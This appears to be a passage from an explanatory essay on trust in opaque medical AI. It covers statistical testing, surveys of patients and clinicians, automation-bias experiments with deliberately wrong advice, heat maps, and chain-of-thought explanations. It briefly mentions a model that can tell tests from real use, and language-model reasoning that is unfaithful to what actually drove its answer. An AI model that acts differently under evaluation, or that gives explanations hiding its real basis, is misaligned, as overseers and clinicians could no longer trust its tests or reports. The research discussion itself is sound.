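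A larger test helps only if it includes enough of the right patients. In a test of 150 doses drawn evenly from the whole population, about 15 would come from the small site. Even if all 15 were correct, the upper bound on that site's error rate would be about 18%. If the testers had worked only at the large site, they would have learned nothing about the small one. Statisticians call it a distribution shift when the cases in use differ from those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini warned of this in 1993, noting that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. A model that can distinguish tests from use also breaks the assumption that tests are representative. Kasneci and Kasneci caution that compliance under one form of oversight may not carry over to another.

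### Whether running the program is enough

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, claims that being able to run a black-box model at will is both necessary and sufficient for judging whether to trust it, while being able to interpret it is neither. Shen defines trustworthiness relative to a contract, which specifies the cases the model will face, the tasks it must do and what counts as success. Judging the model means estimating the probability that it will meet the contract, given the evidence about its behaviour. Shen says sufficiency follows from these definitions, because anyone who can run the model on any data can collect such evidence.

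Testing is sufficient under Shen's definitions, but most of the difficulty for a hospital lies in meeting them. Shen treats the model as a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input, so each update creates a new model that the hospital has to test again. The contract must also be precise, but the hospital may not know what next year's patients will be like. Running the program produces doses but doesn't show which doses are right. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort in practice. For a failure rate of one in a billion, it could take longer than anyone has, so testing is sufficient only for someone who has unlimited time and can find out the correct answers.

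The claim of necessity is weaker, as Shen partly admits. When both the model and the contract are simple, knowing the inner workings can be enough. A pharmacist who reads a three-line dose formula and sees that it matches the textbook needn't run it 150 times. Shen argues that this approach scales badly, which is true of large programs, but that makes running them necessary only in practice, not logically. A person can also trust a model without running it personally. For example, a patient can rely on the hospital's tests if there is good reason to trust the hospital.

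Shen still thinks looking inside a model is useful for finding reasons to distrust it. In one example, an image classifier identified chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon. Anyone who knew this could predict, before seeing any failures, that it would fail on pictures of sauce without spoons. Similarly, an engineer who found that the dosing program ignored kidney function would have a good reason to check its doses for every patient with kidney disease, however many cases the program had already handled without error.

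## Surveys and interviews on what makes people trust an opaque system

A hospital that has tested its dosing program still needs pharmacists who will use it and patients who will accept it. Researchers have therefore asked doctors, nurses and patients what would make them trust a system whose workings they cannot follow. Their answers describe attitudes, which may not match conduct. For example, a pharmacist who says she distrusts the program may be too busy to check its doses. The answers also can't show whether trust is justified, since the program's error rate doesn't depend on people's opinions of it.

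Researchers who study trust don't all measure the same thing. In *‘Opacity’ and ‘Trust’*, Freiman, McAndrews and colleagues (2025) describe the many measures in use and suggest that policymakers adopt a standard index for AI. They also dispute the common belief that people always trust a system more when it becomes less opaque.

### Rating imaginary cases

One method is to write short clinical cases, called vignettes, and ask people how much they would trust the AI in each. Researchers vary the details, such as whether the AI explains its answer, and measure how much the ratings change. Comillas, a university in Madrid, describes a proposal to use vignettes in this field because they imitate real decisions without putting patients at risk.

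The size of an effect in a vignette study depends partly on how the researchers write the cases. If accuracy varies only from 90% to 95%, while an explanation is either present or absent, the explanation will probably seem to matter more. A professional may also have good reason to discount an accuracy figure that she cannot trace to a validation study. Reading about a system is also very different from having used it for a year and seen it fail. Participants rating a vignette have no queue of patients and don't have to answer for a wrong decision, so researchers cannot tell from the ratings what the same people would do on a ward.

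Patients respond to how a doctor appears to use the program. In two vignette experiments, Schaffernak and colleagues (2026) found that AI support seemed more acceptable when it helped with analysis rather than with the decision, or when the doctor visibly remained independent. But patients can see only whether a doctor appears independent. A doctor who says "I looked at the scan myself, and I agree with the program" may have studied the scan for ten minutes or only glanced at it.

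### The doctor as a black box

Peters argues that human judgement is opaque too, yet people worry less about their doctors than about programs. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, offer an explanation. From five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people, they concluded that people resist medical AI partly because algorithms seem hard to understand, and partly because people wrongly believe that they understand how doctors decide.

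Psychologists usually expose an illusion of this kind by asking for an explanation. Someone rates how well she understands the way a doctor recognises skin cancer, writes down the steps, then rates her understanding again. If she can only write "he looks at the mole", her second rating will probably be lower.

A poster by Cadario (2020) and his co-authors reports what happened when they intervened to increase people's sense of understanding. These are average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

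| | Doctor | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding, without the intervention | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| Felt understanding, with the intervention | 5.79 | 5.71 |
| Intention to use, without the intervention | 5.18 | 4.61 |
| Intention to use, with the intervention | 5.32 | 5.31 |

Without the intervention, people felt they understood the doctor better than the algorithm and were more willing to use a doctor. The intervention nearly eliminated both differences. This suggests that people prefer doctors partly because they unfairly hold the algorithm's opacity against it while overlooking the doctor's.

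But the ratings measure how well people *felt* they understood. Someone whose rating rises from 4.20 to 5.71 may be no better at predicting the algorithm's next answer or at noticing when it is wrong. A company could use the same technique to make people more willing to use a bad program.

### What patients would give up for an explanation

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of hospital patients on the subject, with 13,806 respondents at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Staff handed out the questionnaires or left them in places such as waiting rooms, so the respondents are not a random sample. About half came from radiology departments, and 72% said they knew little or nothing about AI.

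Most respondents (57.6%) were positive about AI in medicine, but their support depended on what the AI would do. About 68% liked the idea of certified software giving doctors a second opinion, and 55% liked the idea of AI diagnosing cancer. Only 43% agreed that they would trust "a highly accurate AI" to make a vital decision for them. When asked to assume that AI and doctors were about equally accurate, 72.9% wanted the two to make the diagnosis together, with the doctor having the final say. Few wanted doctors alone (6.6%) or AI alone (4.4%).

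In one question, patients chose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decision path was clearly comprehensible and one with "a higher accuracy" whose path was not. Most (70.2%) chose the explainable system, with support ranging from 62.8% in Asia to 80.8% in South America.

The question does not show how much accuracy these patients would give up, because it does not specify the difference between "high" and "higher". Suppose two programs each read the mammograms of 1,000 women with cancer. If the explainable program finds 900 of the cancers and the opaque one finds 901, many women might accept one more missed cancer in exchange for an explanation. If the opaque program finds 990, choosing the explainable one would mean 90 more missed cancers. A patient could sensibly choose the explainable program in the first case and the opaque one in the second, but the survey allowed only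 one answer. The explainable option also came with a path that the patient could follow, which a hospital cannot promise if it buys a neural network with heat maps.

Patients disagreed more about which errors they would tolerate. While 46.5% preferred an AI that almost never misses a diagnosis but often raises false alarms, 36.3% preferred one that rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses a diagnosis. These preferences are relevant to where a hospital should set the cutoff for flagging a possible diagnosis, which it can adjust without explaining any score.

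Of the 199 patients who described their health as very poor, 26.6% held extremely negative views of AI in medicine, compared with 2.2% of all respondents. That group is small, but a hospital that looks only at the overall figure could overlook people who depend heavily on its care.

The researchers collected all these answers in 2023. Keno Bressem, a senior author, said in a press release carried by the German science news service idw that language models had advanced considerably since then and that attitudes might have changed. The group has begun a follow-up with the same questionnaire.

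Some discomfort with medical AI has little to do with opacity. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, a 2025 survey of the public, found that 42.39% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in health care. When the question specified that AI would use their health data with their consent, 64.69% were comfortable. When it specified that the data would have no names attached but would be used without consent, 52.61% were uncomfortable. Consent doesn't make a program more accurate or easier to follow, but it does affect whether patients think the hospital is treating them properly, which is closer to what Baier and Hawley mean by trust.

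### Clinicians who use what they worry about

Doctors and nurses have taken up AI quickly while expressing serious doubts about it. *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports a 2026 American survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells medical information, in which 74% of clinicians expressed concern about "deskilling" (77% of doctors and 70% of nurses), as did 68% of patients. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*, the company defined deskilling as overreliance that reduces people's skills and their ability to spot errors or poor recommendations. The widely repeated 74% figure measures fear of such a decline, and only comparing clinicians' performance over time could show whether it is happening.

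The same clinicians reported using AI more. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly three-quarters of doctors used it at work at least once a week, up from 38% a year earlier. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, the share of doctors who used it several times a day rose from 10% to 38%.

The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of surveyed doctors used AI in their practices in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. The increase may be somewhat smaller, because eMarketer's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026) describes the 81% as doctors whose organisation used AI in some capacity, and compares the earlier 38% with the 72% who had at least one known use. *81% of Doctors Now Use AI, But Who Owns the Liability?* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 88% of the doctors were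 concerned about losing skills.

Using AI does not seem to remove doubts about it. epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians, about seven in ten of whom used AI at work. Lack of trust was a problem for 82% of the whole sample and 89% of active users. Perhaps the users had seen more mistakes, since they often mentioned invented facts and inconsistent performance. But a clinician who called lack of trust "a problem" might have meant that she distrusted the tools or that her colleagues' distrust was holding them back.

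Clinicians who use AI without trusting it may still be relying on it sensibly if they check its answers. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 77% said they verified AI outputs, mostly by consulting trusted databases or following the sources cited. About half of clinicians wanted AI to be required to show detailed reasoning, while 72% of doctors wanted to see citations. They seem to check an answer against an outside source, as the pharmacist does with her published formula. Wolters Kluwer has an interest in this finding, since it owns UpToDate, one of the databases it names. The method works for programs that write text about published medicine, but not for one that gives a radiologist a score of 0.94, which has no citation to look up.

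The 77% figure also relies on clinicians' own reports of how diligent they are. In the same survey, 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an answer was clinically valid without an outside source. Some may count a moment's thought as verification. To find out, researchers would have to observe them at work or test whether they catch wrong answers.

### Leaving the checking to the institution

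In longer conversations, clinicians can say what they want explained. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The original study had asked what information they needed about AI systems that support clinical decisions. Mingels sorted their answers using European guidelines for trustworthy AI, regrouped them into five themes, and then examined how the participants dealt with knowledge and responsibility.

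The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared more about how to use an output and what to do next, and some tried out systems to get a practical feel for them. Both groups largely left trust and accountability to institutions, such as the organisations that approve or supply a system. This is close to what Giddens described, but the clinicians also reported little legal or organisational support when they were uncertain or something went wrong. Sixteen interviews are too few to establish how common this attitude is, and the original interviewers set out to study information rather than trust.

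Other evidence suggests that many clinicians don't know what their institutions do. Only 27% of those in the Wolters Kluwer survey knew of a published AI policy at their workplace, up from 21% in 2025. Of those who did, 35% knew of guidelines for checking accuracy, and 22% (about 6% of all clinicians surveyed) said the policies divided responsibility between clinicians and AI tools. A doctor may still be right to leave the checking to her hospital, just as the patient with the potassium result relied on an assessor he had never heard of. But she would be wrong to do so if the hospital assumed that she was checking.

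People may also ask more of institutions once they have thought about the subject. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports surveys of 29 people before a series of workshops and 22 people afterwards. At first, people's criteria for trust concerned information, such as sources and whether the use of AI was disclosed. Later they mentioned traceability, audits, documentation and human supervision. The share with little or no trust fell from seven of the 29 to two of the 22, but nobody in the second group reported full trust. Because the workshop organisers did not match individuals between the two surveys, the change may reflect who answered.

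The participants rejected one of the proposed safeguards, a record of AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. Their support for a right to human contact weakened in the scenarios with the highest stakes, because they doubted that anyone could provide it.

### How much explanations matter

Patients and clinicians, whether they rate vignettes or answer direct questions, mostly want a person to remain in charge, but they disagree about explanations. In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 70.2% of patients chose the explainable system over a more accurate opaque one. Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026), in *Towards HCXAI*, interviewed six health professionals in Spain and collected questionnaires from 41, and found that clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust. The results could differ because professionals are better placed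 than most patients to judge a validation study.

It could also be due to the questions. The patients had to choose between an explanation and an unspecified gain in accuracy, and could not say how much clinical testing mattered to them. The professionals could, but they may have ranked the factors by what they think *ought* to matter, knowing that validation is the respectable answer. If so, their ranking reflects what they think would justify trust more than what influences it.

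Another possibility is that people want explanations for something other than trust. The professionals in the smaller study ranked explanations below validation but consistently asked for them as a tool to support their work. The Dutch clinicians likewise wanted guidance they could act on more than technical transparency. A radiologist might accept a program because of its test results and still want to know where on the image to look.

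Fieldwork can show what people do with that information. Lebovitz and colleagues observed radiologists working with opaque tools and saw that some questioned the tools' results while others did not. Both groups might say in a survey that explanations are important and that they always check the results.

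## Experiments on explanations and on wrong advice

Observation alone could not show which radiologists in Lebovitz's fieldwork were right to question an opaque tool. To find out, researchers need cases with known answers and control over what the tool advises. They can then measure how often people follow good and bad advice. They can also test whether people who see the tool's reasons catch more of its mistakes, and so need to trust it less.

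Developers can supply reasons by building an interpretable model, which a person can follow directly, or by keeping the black box and adding a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards.

### Models simple enough to follow

An interpretable model can be a simple table of points. For example, a clinic might give a woman three points for a lump her doctor can feel, two for being over 60 and one if her mother had breast cancer, and refer anyone with four or more. A doctor who knows that the lump is an old, harmless cyst can subtract three points and see the new total, but she cannot adjust a neural network's score of 0.94 in this way.

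The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her main reason, which Hatherley and colleagues quote, is that an explanation completely faithful to a black box would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation simple enough to be useful must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere.

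The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have sometimes struggled to match black boxes on complex tasks, while Rudin denies that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. The answer probably depends on the task. In the clinic's table, someone has already summarized the patient in a few meaningful facts. A mammogram reaches the program as a vast number of brightness values that mean nothing individually, so it is much harder to write a short rule for them.

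A less accurate model may be the better choice if people catch more of its errors. Suppose a doctor catches half the errors of a model she can follow, but only one in ten of a black box's. If the interpretable model is wrong in 5% of cases and the black box in 3%, then 2.5% of patients end up with an uncorrected error with the interpretable model, and 2.7% with the black box. But this assumes that seeing a model's reasons helps doctors catch its errors, and most experiments on that question concern post hoc explanations.

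### How a heat map is made

The best-known post hoc explanation for images is the saliency map, a kind of heat map. One common method works like this:

1. The program scores the image, say at 0.94.
2. A second procedure calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel.
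3. The procedure colours the pixels with the largest changes and lays the colours over the image.

Other methods need no access to the network's internal workings. One, LIME, hides different parts of the image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between a baseline score and the actual score among the features.

These methods can mislead even when their calculations are correct. Suppose a program gives a high score if it detects either a spiky edge or a cluster of white specks, and an image has both.

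| Visible in the image | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.03 |
| Spiky edge only | 0.94 |
| White specks only | 0.94 |
| Both | 0.94 |

If a method hides one sign at a time, the score stays at 0.94, so its map marks neither as important. SHAP instead adds the signs one after the other, in every possible order, and averages the results. Whichever sign comes first raises the score by 0.91 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.455. Added to the starting score of 0.03, these shares give 0.94. But a radiologist might infer that without the specks the score would drop to about 0.49, when it wouldn't change. A list of separate contributions cannot show that the program needs only one of the two signs to give the high score.

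A saliency map also doesn't show how the program interpreted the area it marks. Rudin complains that such maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking". Even a map that looks sensible is weak evidence that the program is sound. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Julius Adebayo and others, which found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

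### What a rise in average accuracy can hide

In the standard experiment, participants first judge a set of cases alone, then judge cases with advice from a program. The researchers arrange for the advice to be right on some cases and wrong on others. Some participants also see an explanation of the advice. The researchers can then compare accuracy with and without advice, separately for right and wrong advice.

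Experiments need to measure the two kinds of error separately because the average can improve while one kind gets worse. Suppose a doctor judges 100 cases, and the program's advice is right on 80 of them.

| | Right alone | Right with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases with correct advice | 56 (70%) | 72 (90%) |
| 20 cases with wrong advice | 14 (70%) | 8 (40%) |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 80 |

Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but her errors in the cases where the program's advice is wrong double from 6 to 12. Six patients she would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis because of the program.

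Whether she gains overall depends on how often the advice is right. If correct advice raises her accuracy by *g* and wrong advice lowers it by *l*, and a share *a* of the advice is correct, the net change is

ag − (1 − a)l

which is positive only if a > l/(g + l). Here g is 20 points and l is 30, so she gains if more than 60% of the advice is correct. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the program's accuracy falls below that, she would do better without it, unless she notices the change and becomes more careful.

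Dermatologists showed the same pattern in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They classified 24 cases, and their accuracy rose by about one percentage point on average after they saw the AI's advice. Correct advice raised it by 3 points, and wrong advice lowered it by 7. At those rates, the advice would have to be right more than 70% of the time to improve accuracy overall.

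An average result also depends on the mix of right and wrong advice the researchers chose. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosing from pictures of eardrums improved their accuracy from 64% to 75%, but the fictitious program was right about 18 images and wrong about only three. Participants had also been less accurate on those three before seeing any advice, so without the unaided round, researchers would have blamed the program for errors that people make anyway. Doctors most need explanations to help them reject wrong advice, but *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only correct advice. Its favourable result for explanations therefore cannot show whether they help in this way.

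### Bad advice on purpose

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known test of whether explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, which included test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half the participants also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

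The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The model's heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, so anyone who understood the maps had a strong reason to ignore the prediction.

| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% unaided |
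|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps made little difference to the harm from the biased models. They raised accuracy with those models by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they could have helped somewhat or done slight damage. Without heat maps, a biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary prediction raised it.

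Experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

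The differences are large, but the radiologists had no unaided round, so nobody knows how many of the 12 images they would have misjudged anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpret a test set of 60 mammography cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI program. On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with the program.

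Eye tracking showed that readers fixated slightly less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. Such a small change can hardly explain the large fall in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases that the program wrongly marked, readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The program marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and the highest score on one normal image was only 35. Six of the ten readers would have recalled that woman without the program, but only two with it. Perhaps the low score reassured them. If so, the researchers counted the mark as wrong advice even though its score correctly showed readers that the level of suspicion was low.

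Wrong advice can also make people more confident. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. Correct advice on everyday cases raised their accuracy by 13.2 points. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 points, yet their confidence rose by 5.7 points, so a hospital could not detect the drop in accuracy by asking those doctors how confident they were.

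In an experiment that varied the supposed source of advice, wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether or not they thought it came from an AI system.

### Learning from patients who contradict the program

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors stop following a bad program once they see how its patients fare. They ran two experiments with 223 physicians, each of whom treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An "AI" had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

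In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct rating of its effectiveness was 50 out of 100. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
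|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians' own choices explain part of the failure. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the "high" label, which left about three untreated patients for comparison, too few to judge the drug. Because they trusted the label, they stopped collecting the evidence that could have shown it was wrong, much like the simulated users in Biswas's model who never verify an answer.

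This excuse doesn't apply to the useless drug. The average physician treated about 11 of the patients with the "low" label, left about 19 untreated, and saw both groups recover at about the same rate. That was enough to suggest that the drug did little or nothing, yet the average rating was 47.2.

Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and they knew nothing else about this disease. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed that it had. That could justify treating more of the patients labelled "high" at the start, but it is harder to see how it could justify the final ratings, after 60 results.

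The experiments also had no group that saw the same labels from a human source. The team had earlier found similar errors among internet volunteers, using labels that it did not explicitly attribute to AI. The results are therefore stronger evidence about the influence of labels than about AI in particular. They also bear on surveys of trust, because in the first experiment neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability predicted how they used the drug.

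A doctor who has used a program for a year has mostly seen what happens when she trusts it, and even clear feedback may not correct her view of it. This is another reason for a hospital to keep its own record of outcomes.

### Whether explanations mislead

In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues called post hoc explanations in medicine "fool's gold". As Hatherley and colleagues summarise the argument, these methods cannot give the real reasons for an output, only rationalisations of it. Users want to engage critically with the program, and a rationalisation satisfies that wish without improving their understanding. A doctor who has studied a heat map may wrongly feel that she has checked the score.

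Some experiments support this worry. Malin Eiband and colleagues gave "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no information, to people who then reported about as much trust as with real ones. Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Scientists learn from idealised models they know are false, such as frictionless planes, and a heat map might help a doctor in the same way. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who had heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who had only the black box's prediction. Their reliance on the program was also better calibrated, since they were more likely to follow it when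 it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

They also cite Xinru Wang and Ming Yin, who found that some explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if the input changed. This is better evidence of understanding than the ratings in Cadario's surveys. It suggests that explanations can reduce ignorance about a program's behaviour, even if they do not reveal the steps inside it.

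So heat maps could misdescribe the model, as Babic argues, and still sometimes help, as Hatherley and colleagues argue. Experiments have produced different results on how often they help. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

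The kind of error may explain why Senoner's radiologists benefited and Jabbour's clinicians did not. If a program mistakes a shadow for a lesion, the map highlights the shadow, and the radiologist can see that it is harmless. With the model that relied on age, a clinician had to notice that the map highlighted bone, realize that the model was using the bones, conclude that its rating was worthless, and then diagnose the patient without it. Sarah Jabbour, who led that study, said that clinicians have to understand both what an explanation is communicating and the explanation itself. A heat map may therefore be most useful for isolated mistakes and least useful for a systematic bias, the fault a hospital would most like its doctors to notice.

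Hatherley and colleagues also object to a double standard, since human explanations can be biased and encourage overconfidence too. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban heat maps for being imperfect. But before counting heat maps as a safeguard, a hospital would still need evidence that doctors who use them make fewer errors when the program is wrong.

### Reasons in words

A large language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, as a step-by-step argument known as a chain of thought. Unlike a patch of colour, these sentences contain claims that a doctor can test. If the explanation is that a lesion takes up contrast dye and so is not a simple cyst, she can check the scan for the dye, and she knows whether the conclusion follows.

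Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three forms of written advice. They randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist the same 20 cases. One group worked alone. Each of the other groups received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in a different form: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a chain of thought. The advice included the model's mistakes.

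| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's chain of thought helped radiologists judge when to follow its advice. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out a chain of thought, so the radiologists who saw one received better advice. In an analysis limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain of thought had no significant advantage. The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases in which advice made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, radiologists still did better with the chain of thought.

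When the advice was wrong, radiologists who saw a chain of thought followed it in 30.4% of cases. Those who saw a bare diagnosis followed it in 25.0% to 30.6%, depending on whether the few words that came with it were correct. Written reasoning therefore didn't help radiologists resist errors any more than almost no explanation did. Those who saw the list of five did much worse, accepting 63.3% to 80.0% of the wrong first choices, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of anything else.

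The radiologists also don't seem to have checked the reasoning closely. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 90.8% of the time if the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% if it contained errors. With only 20 cases, a difference this small means little, but careful readers should have been more hesitant when the reasoning was faulty.

A sound argument may also fail to describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what determined the output. They could test this by adding an irrelevant remark to a case, for example that a senior colleague suspects a stroke. If the model then changes its diagnosis to stroke, the remark caused the change, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Reasoning that cites only features of the scan would be unfaithful, even if it is medically sound.

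Spitzer and colleagues note that earlier research has found such explanations unfaithful to the model's decision, and therefore of little help in verifying its reasoning. A doctor can still use the text as an argument about the patient, as she might use a textbook. But if a model relied on a patient's age and its explanation mentioned only the lungs, she would be even less likely to discover the bias than Jabbour's clinicians, whose heat maps at least highlighted the bones.

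Fluent advice can also be wrong, and researchers have begun to plant errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares doctors who receive some erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive only error-free ones. Both groups have a language model, so any difference comes from the errors rather than from having AI help. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, and the graders did not know each participant's group. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study of this general kind, in which physicians using a language model showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong.

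Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, not significantly higher than the 74% scored by those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Results vary with how doctors receive the help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, live assistance during the consultation raised the share of cases with a correct diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, after statistical adjustment. A hospital that only warned its doctors about automation bias might miss gains like these.

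### Showing people when a program is reliable

Developers can tell users how often a program is right instead of explaining how it works. That approach fits computational reliabilism better, but an overall accuracy figure can mislead a doctor about a particular case.

Suppose a program is right in 90% of cases and a doctor in 80%. If she knows only these figures, she should defer to the program whenever they disagree. But suppose that for younger women with dense breasts, the program is right 65% of the time and she is right 75%. She would then be deferring on these patients even though she is the better judge. She could learn this from a record of how the program did on similar past cases.

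Existing designs partly meet this need. In *Designing for Complementarity*, Rubegni, Ayoub and colleagues (2024) developed a prototype for thyroid disease that shows clinicians earlier patients who resemble the present one and received the same label from the model. If it also showed what those patients turned out to have, clinicians would have a small local track record for the model. *Do as AI say* suggests letting new users practise on a library of test cases chosen to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. A radiologist could learn in an afternoon that a program misses tumours near the chest wall, which might otherwise take her years to discover.

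The wording of an accuracy figure might matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students classified tissue samples with an AI's help. Researchers told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others the equivalent, that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no figure. The study found that warning people about error reduced the bias they picked up from the AI.

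A program can also show how confident it is in each answer. According to the RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammogram experiment, Thomas Dratsch recommended this afterwards, along with teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a randomised trial of a similar idea. Physicians see the language model's baseline accuracy, then a colour for each case showing how much confidence to place in its recommendation. Such signals can work only if they are lower when the answer is wrong. A model that rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80 would probably show high confidence in its mistakes.

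Developers can also make doctors wait, or record their own judgement, before the advice appears. Hatherley and colleagues recommend such "cognitive forcing" to reduce automation bias. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which participants judged cases from testimony, some before they saw an AI's assessment and some after. Those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. In the two cases where the AI was right, 26 of the 74 participants who judged first got both right, compared with 48 of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first.

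A hospital choosing between these arrangements has to make the same calculation as the doctor with 100 cases. If its program is seldom wrong and doctors' unaided judgement is weak, showing the advice first may save more patients than it harms. For cancers the program misses, the opposite order is safer, because a radiologist who has already marked a tumour at least has to decide whether to erase the mark.

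## Trials in patients and the record of systems in use

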